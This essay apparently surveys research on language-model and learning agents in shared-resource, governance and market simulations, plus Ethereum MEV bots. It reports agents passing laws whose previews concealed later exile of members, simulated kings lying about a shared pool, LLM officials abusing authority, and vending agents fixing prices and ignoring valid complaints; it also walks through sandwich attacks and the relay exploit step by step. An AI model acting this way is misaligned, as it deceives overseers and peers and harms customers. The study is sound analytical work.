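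Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which suggests that it agreed to terms that were too unfavourable to it. The figures are very uncertain (±0.62 for Claude), so the loss may be due to chance. If the loss is real, the right to refuse contracts did not protect Claude, because a player has to recognise a bad deal to veto it.

A veto also doesn't protect people who are not players. In their impact statement, Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can be harmful if the agents disregard others' interests, and name collusion as an example. A price truce between two vending agents could pass any vote between them because the customers who pay the higher prices can't vote.

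## Shared fisheries: punishment, exclusion and laws written by agents

A contract protects people best when everyone it affects can refuse it. That is hard to arrange in a shared fishery, where each boat's catch leaves less for the others and nobody can easily keep newcomers out. Economists call fisheries, groundwater and grazing land of this kind common-pool resources.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, models the problem as a lake that five language-model agents share. If the lake starts round *t* with *S*<sub>*t*</sub> fish and the agents catch *H*<sub>*t*</sub> between them, the next round starts with

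*S*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = min(*C*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, 2 × max(0, *S*<sub>*t*</sub> − *H*<sub>*t*</sub>))

After each round, the fish left in the lake double, up to the lake's capacity *C*. Each of the five agents needs seven fish a round to survive, or 35 in total. With a capacity of 100, they can catch 50 a round indefinitely, because the remaining 50 double back to 100.

Agents are tempted to overfish because the others bear most of the loss. Suppose the lake is below capacity and five agents will share all the fish equally in the next round, which is the last. An agent that catches one extra fish now gains 1, but there will be two fewer fish in the last round, so each agent loses 0.4. The agent is 0.6 better off, and the other four lose 1.6 between them. If all five do it, each gains 1 fish now and loses 2 in the last round.

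Language models often overuse such resources. In GovSim, the 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues that Rehm's builds on, most groups failed to preserve the stock. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues gave four agents a shared renewable energy reserve and no way to communicate. GPT, Gemini and Grok models all preserved the reserve when demand did not exceed its maximum replenishment. When demand was 20 per cent above that maximum, the agents requested 1.21 times the maximum on average and ran the reserve down, reducing their own later supply. The researchers calculated that even purely self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they had given enough weight to the future.

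### Protecting the stock by removing rivals

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied the problem with agents that learned by trial and error. In their game, agents gather apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples are close by, a 1 per cent chance if one or two are, and no chance if none are. An area that the agents strip completely therefore stays bare until the end of the 1,000-step game.

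In earlier experiments, people could pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with a "time-out beam", which removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Nobody gains or loses points directly, but the target cannot gather apples while it is out, and the attacker loses a little time aiming.

At first the agents moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 games they gathered so well that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about game 1,500 they increasingly used the beam to keep rivals away from apples, initially when apples were scarce and later even when there were plenty. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

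The stock recovered because fewer agents were gathering at any one time, not because they had learned restraint. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it. It collected more apples than the others, which stripped most of the rest of the map.

When every agent had a beam, the effect on equality depended on the map. Walled regions with a single entrance were easy to guard, and the first agent to learn this could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was also more fertile than the rest, the other agents never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no walls, being the first to learn gave no such advantage.

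An agent got more reward by using the beam whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. But average rewards were highest when seven agents did not use it. So the beam eased one social dilemma and created another. This is not specification gaming, because the researchers had not given the beam a purpose that agents could defeat. It would have been if a real community had introduced the beam to punish overfishing, because agents fired at competitors whether or not those competitors had overfished.

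### Punishing the wrong agents

In theory, small fines can sustain cooperation. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, analyse a game in which five players can each pay 1 into a fund, which is tripled and shared equally. A player who pays in gets back only 0.6 of that contribution, losing 0.4. If the other four players each fine anyone who doesn't pay, a fine above 0.1 from each makes paying worthwhile. Learning agents in simulations needed somewhat larger fines. They cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 and above, but at 0.2 only if punishing cost the punisher no more than 0.4.

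Working out whom to punish is harder. In Tang and colleagues' method, each agent trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would hurt it most, then fines those actions in proportion to the harm. In a two-player coin-collecting game, agents earned 24.6 points in total with this network and 0.01 with an untrained one. But the method defines a defection as whatever harms the punisher. This could be a problem in a fishery, where even a fair catch leaves less for everyone else.

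For comparison, the researchers also tested an older method that gives agents a bonus for punishing. In the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action, never learned to collect coins, and earned very little in the game itself. This is a clear case of specification gaming, because the bonus was meant to encourage cooperation but gave the agents a reason to punish each other constantly.

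Punishment can lower a group's total reward even when it increases cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, had five learning agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Under one of their reward schemes, when an agent punished a defector, both lost 3 points. Agents cooperated most when both their partners and outsiders could punish them, but they earned the most when only their partners could. Choosing the rule that produced the most cooperative moves would therefore have reduced the group's earnings.

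Language models seem to use punishment poorly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and language-model agents in a four-player contribution game. The option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the agents' by between 0.25 and 2.32, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which language-model agents designed their own rules by discussion. They never proposed that agents should pay to punish one another, preferring penalties that the simulation would administer.

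### Writing laws for the lake

Rehm's agents can write such penalties themselves. After each round of fishing, they discuss the state of the lake, and each can propose a law as a short Python program. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the current state. If a proposal fails this test, for example because it creates fish out of nothing, its author has two chances to repair it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

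The game lasts up to twelve rounds. An agent that catches fewer than seven fish makes up the difference from its savings, and starves if it can't. Rehm ran three versions, each with and without laws, using eight fairly small or older models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen series and Mistral. Each model played five games per condition, so there were 40 games in each condition. The last two columns give the share of games that lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving.

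| | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Moderate scarcity | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Severe scarcity | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under moderate scarcity, five agents could just survive if they saved fish from the early rounds. Under severe scarcity, the lake could eventually feed only four.

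The improvement under abundance is promising but uncertain. Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely, and the p-value corrected for this is .211. Taken alone, the comparison has a p-value of .035, meaning that a difference this large would be fairly unlikely if laws had no effect. The effect also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five games to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

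The measure of success also has a gap, because it does not count exile as starvation. A group that expels four members and feeds the fifth scores as well as one that keeps all five alive. When Rehm tried to improve the results under severe scarcity, letting the models reason at length and starting the treasury with 100 fish each raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. But all eleven successes with longer reasoning involved removing members, while ten of the eleven with a stocked treasury kept all five. The success rate alone does not show this difference, though Rehm states the limitation and tracks exile separately.

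A third change let one agent in each group enact laws without a vote. Every exile law these agents proposed took effect, but only 15 per cent of groups succeeded. The agents enacted far fewer laws than the groups that reasoned at length, so the experiment can't show whether concentrating power itself caused the low success rate.

### A preview that missed future removals

Agents often proposed exile but rarely approved it. When they had neither longer reasoning nor a stocked treasury, 16.9 per cent of their proposals were exile laws whose preview named a victim, and 1.6 per cent of those passed. Proposed catch limits passed 35.4 per cent of the time.

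The preview is meant to show voters what a law will do, but it runs the law only once, in the current state of the lake. A clause that removes agents if the stock falls to 10 does nothing while the stock is 40, so the removal does not appear in the listed effects. If the law passes, it runs every round, and the clause can later remove an agent without another vote.

In one game, Qwen 3.5 122B proposed a law that limited every catch to seven and recalculated each round who could stay. The test run listed all five agents as active, and they passed it five votes to none. Two rounds later, the law removed four of them. The last agent survived to round twelve, so the game counted as a success.

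The same gap let through a law meant to help poor agents. Mistral Small 4 wrote a law that topped up their savings but did not subtract the fish from the treasury. No agent was poor enough to trigger it during the test, so it passed. Whenever an agent later needed the help, the simulation cancelled the payment because it would have created fish out of nothing.

To measure the effect on voting, Rehm took a conservation law from one of the games. Its last lines removed any agent whose latest catch and savings totalled less than seven. Rehm changed the stock level that triggered the law, so that it took effect either at once or only if the stock fell to 10. Another version raised such an agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent. The table gives approval across 2,382 votes, including those on a fifth version described below.

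| | Takes effect at once | Takes effect if the stock falls to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removes the agent | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| Protects the agent | 60.1% | 63.0% |

Among laws that took effect immediately, those that removed the agent got about 52 percentage points less support than those that protected it, but the gap was only about 8 points when the effect was deferred.

The immediate version also named the victim, so Rehm ran a follow-up to separate the two factors. Removals passed less often when they were immediate or named the victim, and timing had the larger effect. Immediate removals passed 9.3 per cent of the time with a name and 15.0 per cent without one, while deferred removals passed 33.0 per cent with a name and 55.0 per cent without.

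Most voters had noticed the clause. The one-sentence summary they saw mentioned the removal, and two-thirds of them described it when explaining their vote on the deferred version. When Rehm showed them the full code instead, 80 per cent described the removal. They became more cautious about both versions, but the deferred one still passed 35.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for the immediate one.

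The two versions also differ in expected harm, because a deferred removal may never happen. Across all the games, agents enacted 66 exile laws whose preview named nobody, and the group later removed a member in only 24 of those cases. When the preview named a victim, the group removed a member in 28 of 31 cases. Voters therefore had some reason to object less to a deferred removal. The experiment cannot distinguish this reasonable response to a lower risk from a failure to take future harm seriously.

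The experiment also doesn't show that agents planned to get exile past the voters. Rehm chose the trigger levels and measured how agents voted, not why they had drafted such laws. In the original games, exile laws with no visible victim made up only 4.5 per cent of proposals, far fewer than those that named one, although they were more likely to pass. A condition such as "when the stock is critically low" is an obvious way to write an emergency law. But specification gaming doesn't require a plan. A law can satisfy the test and still defeat the purpose of the preview, even if its author was only preparing for a crisis.

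Whether exile leaves an agent worse off depends on what exile is compared with. Under severe scarcity without laws, fewer than one agent in ten survived past round twelve, so an exiled agent would probably have died anyway. It lost the chance to vote on its own removal, a vote it would very likely have won if the preview had named it.

A better preview could test each law on several possible states of the lake, including a nearly empty one, which Rehm notes is possible when laws are written as code. But such a preview might not stop voters from approving the removal of somebody else. In the main experiment, a fifth version of the law deferred the removal and added a sentence naming the agent it would remove. Support fell from 55.0 to 13.9 per cent when that agent was the voter, but only from 54.4 to 51.3 per cent when it was another member.

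### Voting to exile a peer or oneself

Agents also treated themselves differently from others when voting on laws they had written. Of the 701 proposals that could remove members, 689 did not name anyone in the code, so the agent that wrote a proposal often learned whom it would remove only from the preview. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85 per cent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 per cent of the time when the preview named Qwen itself. Seven of the eight models voted for their own proposals more often when the preview named another agent than when it named them.

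Rehm then held the law constant and varied the instructions. The law permanently removed one named agent, either the voter or a peer. Some voters received a short note before the vote. Approval rates in the table are averages over all models and all three scarcity levels.

| Note | Removing a peer | Removing oneself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% |
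| Removal requires a proven violation and a warning | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% |

Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 34 per cent of cases without a note, 91 per cent after the note about duty and 2.5 per cent after the note about their own survival. The duty note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit. In every condition, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90 per cent of ballots, so their stated concern poorly predicted their votes.

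The note about violations and warnings lowered voters' support for removing a peer more than the news that the peer would die did. But the law they were voting on met none of the note's requirements, and more than a fifth still approved it. So the agents gave some weight to due process but did not reliably enforce it.

Under severe scarcity, one group voted to remove four of its five members. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed the law, which removed that agent too. It passed by three votes to two, and three of the four removed agents voted for it. Of the 40 groups that voted on laws under severe scarcity without longer reasoning or a stocked treasury, this was the only one that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation. The law was described as a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. If all five had been there from the start, they would have tied,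 and their order in a list would have decided who stayed.

### Bosses, kings and officials

Rehm's voters had equal rights, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one agent more power than the other three in a simulation called SovSim. The four share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. An agent's payoff is 1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore raises its payoff in that round by 0.25 and lowers each of the others' by 0.75.

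Following a 2011 experiment with people, Borah compared groups of equal agents with groups in which one agent had one of three forms of power. A boss chooses after seeing what the others have taken, but has the same limit of $30 a round. A king also moves last but can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. Each model played five games of each version.

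| | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across the study's eleven models, survival was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could lie. Payoffs also became less equal, by 4.3, 14.6 and 28.6 per cent respectively. The king's unlimited right to take seems to have done more damage than the lying.

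The greedy kings also left themselves worse off. If the others take nothing, a king who empties a full pool earns 40 once and ends the game, while one who takes half earns 35 every round. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what was left, and their groups earned 42 in total on average. Even a king who had kept all of that would have earned far less than the average of 258 that the same model's agents earned as equals. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 test questions about how much an agent could sustainably take, so ignorance does not explain its kings' greed.

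The rules let the king take the whole pool, so doing that is not specification gaming. Lying about the pool's size is closer to it, because the others rely on the king's announcement to decide how much they can safely take, and understating the pool can persuade them to leave more behind. In SovSim, they cannot respond with sanctions or negotiation. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025.

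Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents government roles, such as the treasury or parliament, under three invented constitutions. The constitutions differed in how much power the executive had and who oversaw it, and were not meant to represent real countries. Another language model checked the transcripts for abuses. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one clear case of what the researchers call core corruption, such as a direct abuse of authority.

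| | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 90.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under almost every structure. The table gives this only limited support. The "socialist" constitution, which spread authority most widely, had the lowest rate for four of the six models, but GPT-5-mini did worst under the "communist" one and Claude under the "federal" one. Most of the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per combination, so one run could change a rate considerably.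 A longer run also gives the judge more chances to find at least one abuse.

The researchers also suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure, citing the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was corrupt in every run. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable and had a lower corruption rate under all three constitutions.

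## Trading bots on Ethereum and the auctions meant to end their bidding wars

The last few cases involved simulated fish, coins and taxes, but on Ethereum people lose real money. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. People trade digital currencies on it through programs that hold the money and carry out the trades. Since at least 2017, automated traders, or bots, have profited from the rules that decide whose trade goes first. Those rules have changed several times, partly to limit the damage the bots do.

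People write most of these bots by hand rather than training them. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, describes a common kind. The bot watches pending transactions, copies any that look profitable, substitutes its owner's address, runs the copy to check that it makes money, and submits it with a higher fee. Because people find the exploits, this case cannot show whether an AI system would find them unaided, but it can show who loses money when competitors with a lot at stake keep adapting to new rules.

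### How a sandwich works

A trader sends a transaction to the network, where it normally waits in the "mempool", a publicly visible pool of pending transactions, until someone puts it in a block. Whoever makes the block decides which transactions go in and in what order. Until 2022, blocks were made by "miners", who competed in a computing race to make each one. Since then, they have been made by "validators", whom the protocol picks at random from those who have deposited ETH, Ethereum's currency, as security.

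Each transaction offers a fee, and miners' standard software sorted transactions by fee per unit of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computation, with the highest first. This gave scarce block space to the users willing to pay the most for it. The order within a block hardly matters for simple payments, but it matters for trades, because each trade changes the price for the next.

Many exchanges on Ethereum are pools of two currencies. In the simplest design, the product of the two amounts must stay constant when someone trades, ignoring fees. If a pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 dollars, the product is 2 billion. A person who adds 100,000 dollars leaves 2 billion / 2,100,000 = 952.38 ETH in the pool and receives the other 47.62.

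A bot that sees this order waiting can "sandwich" it by buying just before the person and selling just after:

| | ETH in pool | Dollars in pool | Trader receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | |
| Bot spends $100,000 | 952.38 | 2,100,000 | 47.62 ETH |
| Person spends $100,000 | 909.09 | 2,200,000 | 43.29 ETH |
| Bot sells its 47.62 ETH | 956.71 | 2,090,498 | $109,502 |

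The bot makes 9,502 dollars and the person gets 4.33 ETH less. The bot's profit is exactly what the person could have got by buying without the bot's interference and then selling 4.33 ETH back to the pool.

Under the fee rule, a bot could arrange this order by offering a slightly higher fee than the person for its purchase and a slightly lower one for its sale. Traders can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If the person had refused anything more than 1 per cent below 47.62 ETH, the bot could have spent at most about 10,300 dollars before the person's trade, for a profit of about 1,050 dollars. But a tight limit also makes a trade more likely to fail when the price moves for reasons other than manipulation.

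### Open bidding wars

Anyone who controls the order of transactions can profit from it. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) called this profit "miner extractable value", or MEV; the M now stands for "maximal". They also described how two bots that spotted the same opportunity would each keep replacing their transaction with one that offered a higher fee, until a miner closed the block.

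In November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ETH and sell them to this person for 0.93, a gain of 0.79 ETH, or $267. Two bots made 85 bids within 14 seconds, raising their offers per unit of gas from 25 to 8,856 billionths of an ETH. The block happened to include bids made about five seconds into the contest, so the winner paid only 134 billionths per unit, or about $5 in total. The loser paid about $1.50 for a trade that failed. At the highest bid, the winner's fee would have been about 1 ETH, more than the trade earned.

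Such auctions also hurt people outside them. *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines* (2022) attributes heavy network congestion and higher fees to the auctions.

Bots also gamed the bidding itself, at the miners' expense. Miners' software compared rival transactions by price per unit of gas, on the assumption that they would use similar amounts. Daian and colleagues released a token that let bots store up gas while it was cheap and claim a refund later. A bot could then bid a high price per unit for less gas, so miners put its transaction first but earned less than they expected. Bots soon needed the token to compete. The researchers had also helped to create the competition, since most of the profitable bots appeared shortly after their 2017 report on the opportunity.

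They estimated that the bots took in at least $6 million in revenue, counting only combinations of trades that could not lose money. Some of this trading did no obvious harm, because buying on an exchange where the price is low and selling on one where it is high brings the prices into line. Torres and colleagues separately counted 199,724 cases of front-running, which means trading ahead of someone else's pending order, between July 2015 and November 2020. The front-runners earned $18.4 million from them. Some people who had made expensive mistakes left public messages for the bot that had profited. One asked its owner, "any chance you can find it in your heart to send it back?" Nobody has verified the messages.

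### A private auction

Flashbots, a project that Phil Daian co-founded, moved the bidding off the public network in early 2021. Bot owners, now called "searchers", sent miners "bundles" of transactions in a fixed order, with a sealed bid for each bundle. A miner had to include a bundle unchanged or leave it out, and Flashbots banned miners who broke this rule. Flashbots wanted to make MEV visible, open it to people without expensive equipment, spread the benefits and end the congestion from bidding wars.

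In *A Flash(bot) in the Pan*, Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022) tested some of these aims on about two years of data. By February 2022, miners who used Flashbots controlled 99.9 per cent of Ethereum's mining power. The auction had moved most of the bidding for sandwiches out of public view. Of 99,928 sandwiches between November 2021 and March 2022, 81 per cent went through Flashbots and 13 per cent through other private channels, leaving less than 6 per cent in the public mempool.

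The evidence on congestion is weaker. Gas prices dropped steeply in April 2021, as miners were joining Flashbots, and Weintraub and colleagues think they fell because bots no longer bid against ordinary users. But this argument rests mostly on timing, and prices climbed again from September. According to *Extracting Godl [sic] from the Salt Mines*, one study found that Flashbots did not significantly reduce congestion between Ethereum's computers, and another found that such private channels reduced neither transaction costs nor the risk of front-running. These findings are compatible with a temporary fall in gas prices, but they do not support the broader claim that the auction ended congestion.

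Whether the auction made sandwiching cheaper depends on which cost is meant. A searcher no longer had to pay for attempts that lost the auction, and a bundle guaranteed the right order. But winning became much more expensive:

| Average profit from a sandwich | Without Flashbots | With Flashbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher | 0.13 ETH | 0.02 ETH |
| Miner | 0.048 ETH | 0.125 ETH |

Searchers could not see rival bids, so they bid high to be safe. If the averages describe similar trades, miners' share of the combined profit rose from about 27 to 86 per cent. Searchers' income also became steadier, although 1.6 per cent of the Flashbots sandwiches still lost money, mostly because of faulty code.

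None of this helped the person in the middle, who in the pool example loses 4.33 ETH whether the bot keeps the 9,500 dollars or pays most of it to a miner. Weintraub and colleagues conclude that Flashbots increased total MEV activity, but trading on these exchanges was growing anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the increase Flashbots caused.

The auction did offer users one defence, which was to send their own trades privately too. Miners and validators had mixed incentives to support this. *Decentralized Finance* (2023), a review, describes a model in which they all join a private channel only if the risk of front-running is high enough to drive users away. When the risk is moderate, some stay out because they would lose income from the attacks. Another remedy in the model is for potential victims to promise an extra fee for protection.

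### Theft or a fact of life?

In *Miners, Front-Running-as-a-Service Is Theft*, Juels, Eyal and Kelkar (2021) compared the private auction to a city that sells the right to mug people and spends the proceeds on salaries. They argued that developers should try to prevent MEV, for example by encrypting transactions until their order is settled. Juels disclosed that he was working on fair ordering for the company Chainlink Labs.

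In *MEV wat do*, Daian replied that MEV is fundamental to such systems because some users will always prefer one order of events to another and will pay whoever decides it. Some MEV is also useful, since it rewards traders who keep prices consistent across exchanges and those who close bad loans. Supporters of the auction added that if extraction is unavoidable, it is better to extract MEV without clogging the network.

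Daian's argument is a convincing reason to expect MEV to persist, but a weaker defence of sandwiches, because none of its examples of useful MEV are sandwiches. An exchange needs someone to correct its prices, but that doesn't require pushing up a customer's price before they buy.

Ordering transactions more fairly is difficult, however. One proposal was to shuffle each block at random, but the three transactions in a sandwich would still fall into the right order one time in six. Weintraub and colleagues raise this objection, though they give the figure as one in four. They also point out that a bot could improve its odds by sending many copies of its trades. The extra copies would bring back the congestion.

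### The fee reform of 2021

In August 2021, a reform called EIP-1559 split the transaction fee in two, mainly to make fees easier to predict. The protocol now sets a base fee according to how full recent blocks have been, and destroys that part of the payment. Users can add a tip for the block's maker.

Sandwiching continued after the reform because bots could still pay for their position. Each of a bot's two trades now had to cover the base fee, which made very small sandwiches unprofitable, but large ones could still be profitable. Weintraub and colleagues say that the upgrade containing the reform cut miners' revenue considerably, which made the private auction attractive as a replacement. But this loss cannot be the main reason miners joined, since those with 97.6 per cent of the mining power were already using Flashbots in May, before the upgrade. Some may have joined in anticipation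 of the loss, as Juels and colleagues reported in April that people were already proposing MEV as compensation.

### MEV-Boost and the blank header

When validators replaced miners in 2022, Flashbots introduced MEV-Boost, software that lets a validator hand over the ordering of transactions to specialised "builders". Builders assemble whole blocks and bid for the validator to choose theirs, so a small validator can earn a share of MEV without any trading skill.

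A validator who could see inside the block could take the builder's profitable trades, so an intermediary called a relay first shows the validator only the header, a summary of the block. The relay releases the contents after the validator signs the header. The signature is supposed to commit the validator to that block. A validator who signs two different blocks for the same slot loses part of the deposit, a penalty called "slashing".

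Flashbots' *The Future of MEV is SUAVE* describes the result as a success, but one that shifted the pressure towards centralisation from validators to builders, some of whom had exclusive access to users' orders.

In April 2023, two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used a flaw in this arrangement to take about $25 million from sandwich bots belonging to three traders. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, and DL News' *Court dispatch* give the main steps:

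1. The brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited until the protocol chose one to propose a block.
2. They sent eight bait transactions, which looked like purchases worth sandwiching. The bots responded by buying large amounts of thinly traded coins first.
3. Their validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check those fields and released the contents.
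4. The brothers replaced their purchases with sales and proposed the altered block.

A header with those fields blank is invalid, so the network would reject the original block and the altered one could take its place.

An invented example shows why the bots lost almost everything. A pool holds 1,000 coins and 1,000 dollars, and the product of the two amounts stays constant, as before. A bot expects a large purchase to follow, so it spends 100,000 dollars and gets 990 coins. Instead, somebody sells 1,000 coins, which were worth about 1,000 dollars before the bot arrived, and receives 100,010 dollars. The bot can now sell its 990 coins for only 490 dollars.

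This is a clear case of specification gaming. The relay released a block only after the validator had signed for it, so that the validator could not change it. The brothers supplied a signature that passed the relay's check but did not bind them to the block. The slashing penalty did not deter them, since a validator's entire deposit of 32 ETH was then worth less than $60,000. The losers were trying to exploit what looked like an ordinary trader, but they relied on the same kind of privacy as honest users.

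### Is it fraud to exploit a protocol?

US prosecutors indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud and related offences. DL News calls the case the first criminal prosecution to centre on MEV. Blockworks reports that at the trial in November 2025, prosecutors described a "bait and switch", while the defence compared the scheme to stealing a base in baseball. The jury could not agree on a verdict, so the judge declared a mistrial.

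The dispute was largely about what counts as a rule. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency policy group, argued in a brief that aggressive competition among validators is a normal part of the system, and that not every harm is a legal injury. It objected to the prosecution's theory that an "honest validator" owes others more than the software enforces. At a hearing in 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the slashing penalty operated like a rule. The defence called it merely a "disincentive". Prosecutors replied that MEV-Boost was designed, according to its specifications, to stop validators from modifying blocks, and that Flashbots had patched the flaw within 24 hours. Both facts are good evidence of the rule's purpose, whatever their legal weight.

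On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers, and there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. The relay never checked the blank fields, so she found that they did not affect what it did. Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, quotes her as accepting that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's 'design'", but this was not enough for fraud. She also noted that Ethereum has no terms of use and lacks the safeguards of regulated markets.

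Her reasoning makes it hard to treat a false entry in an unchecked field as fraud, because the entry has no effect. If the software did check the field, it would reject the block and the trick would fail. A false entry that passed a genuine check might be treated differently.

Some supporters of the brothers had hoped to establish that "code is law", but the ruling is narrower. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, Clarke said she was not deciding whether their conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". She compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who borrowed millions from a platform called Mango Markets against nearly worthless collateral. A judge acquitted him of fraud in 2025, partly because the platform had no terms prohibiting this, and prosecutors appealed.

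### Protected trades that bots still sandwich

Many users now send their trades through private channels. In 2022, *SoK* (2022), a review of defences against MEV, found only eight sandwiches around private transactions, and some of those may have been labelling errors. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, found far more between July 2023 and June 2026. Their count includes other blockchains with different protections:

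| | Sandwiches | Bots | Profit before fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum, private transactions | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 |
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $383.4 million |

Two other blockchains, Arbitrum and Monad, had none. The seven Ethereum bots probably belong to one owner. Their activity peaked in April 2026, when they averaged 698 attacks a day over a week.

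The Ethereum figure probably greatly underestimates what users lose. It excludes sandwich attacks in the public mempool, as well as bots that mainly attack there but sometimes catch a private trade. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 2,932 attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024 alone. The victims lost $409,237 and the attackers made $293,786, or about $100 per attack, compared with about $20 in Heimbach and colleagues' figures.

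Part of the leak seems to come from newer auctions meant to benefit users. They show a user's pending trade to searchers, who bid to trade just after it, and the user gets part of the proceeds. The auctions reject bids that would sandwich the user, but a searcher can use the information outside the auction. About 63 per cent of the Ethereum victims appeared in the data of at least one such auction.

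Sending a trade to two of these auctions, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, may be less safe than sending it to either alone. MEV-Share reveals selected details of a trade and a scrambled version of its identifier. MEVBlocker shows identifiers but hides sensitive details and mixes in decoys. A searcher who receives both can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches. A match proves that the trade is real and lets the searcher combine the details. Among victims whom the researchers could link to an auction, 28 per cent appeared in both. A third auction, Blink, shows approved searchers everything and relies on them not to misuse it. Of the linked victims, 62 per cent appeared in Blink, though this does not prove that the attacker got the information there.

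Private trades also become visible when the network discards a block that arrived too late. Heimbach and colleagues found 2,576 more sandwiches around trades exposed this way. Some of those trades then reappeared in the public mempool, where many bots could compete for them. Among the attacks that the researchers could price, attackers who targeted these trades paid 76 per cent of their profit in fees, and the typical attacker kept one cent. When a trade had been visible only in the discarded block, attackers paid 11 per cent and the typical attacker kept $37. But the average profit before fees, which roughly reflects the victim's loss, was over $200 in both groups.

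## Language models in markets: Vending-Bench Arena and Project Deal

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which language models run small businesses. Unlike the hand-written bots on Ethereum, the models decide for themselves how to treat competitors, suppliers and customers. Some have agreed to fix prices, broken those agreements and ignored customers with valid complaints.

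### A year in the vending business

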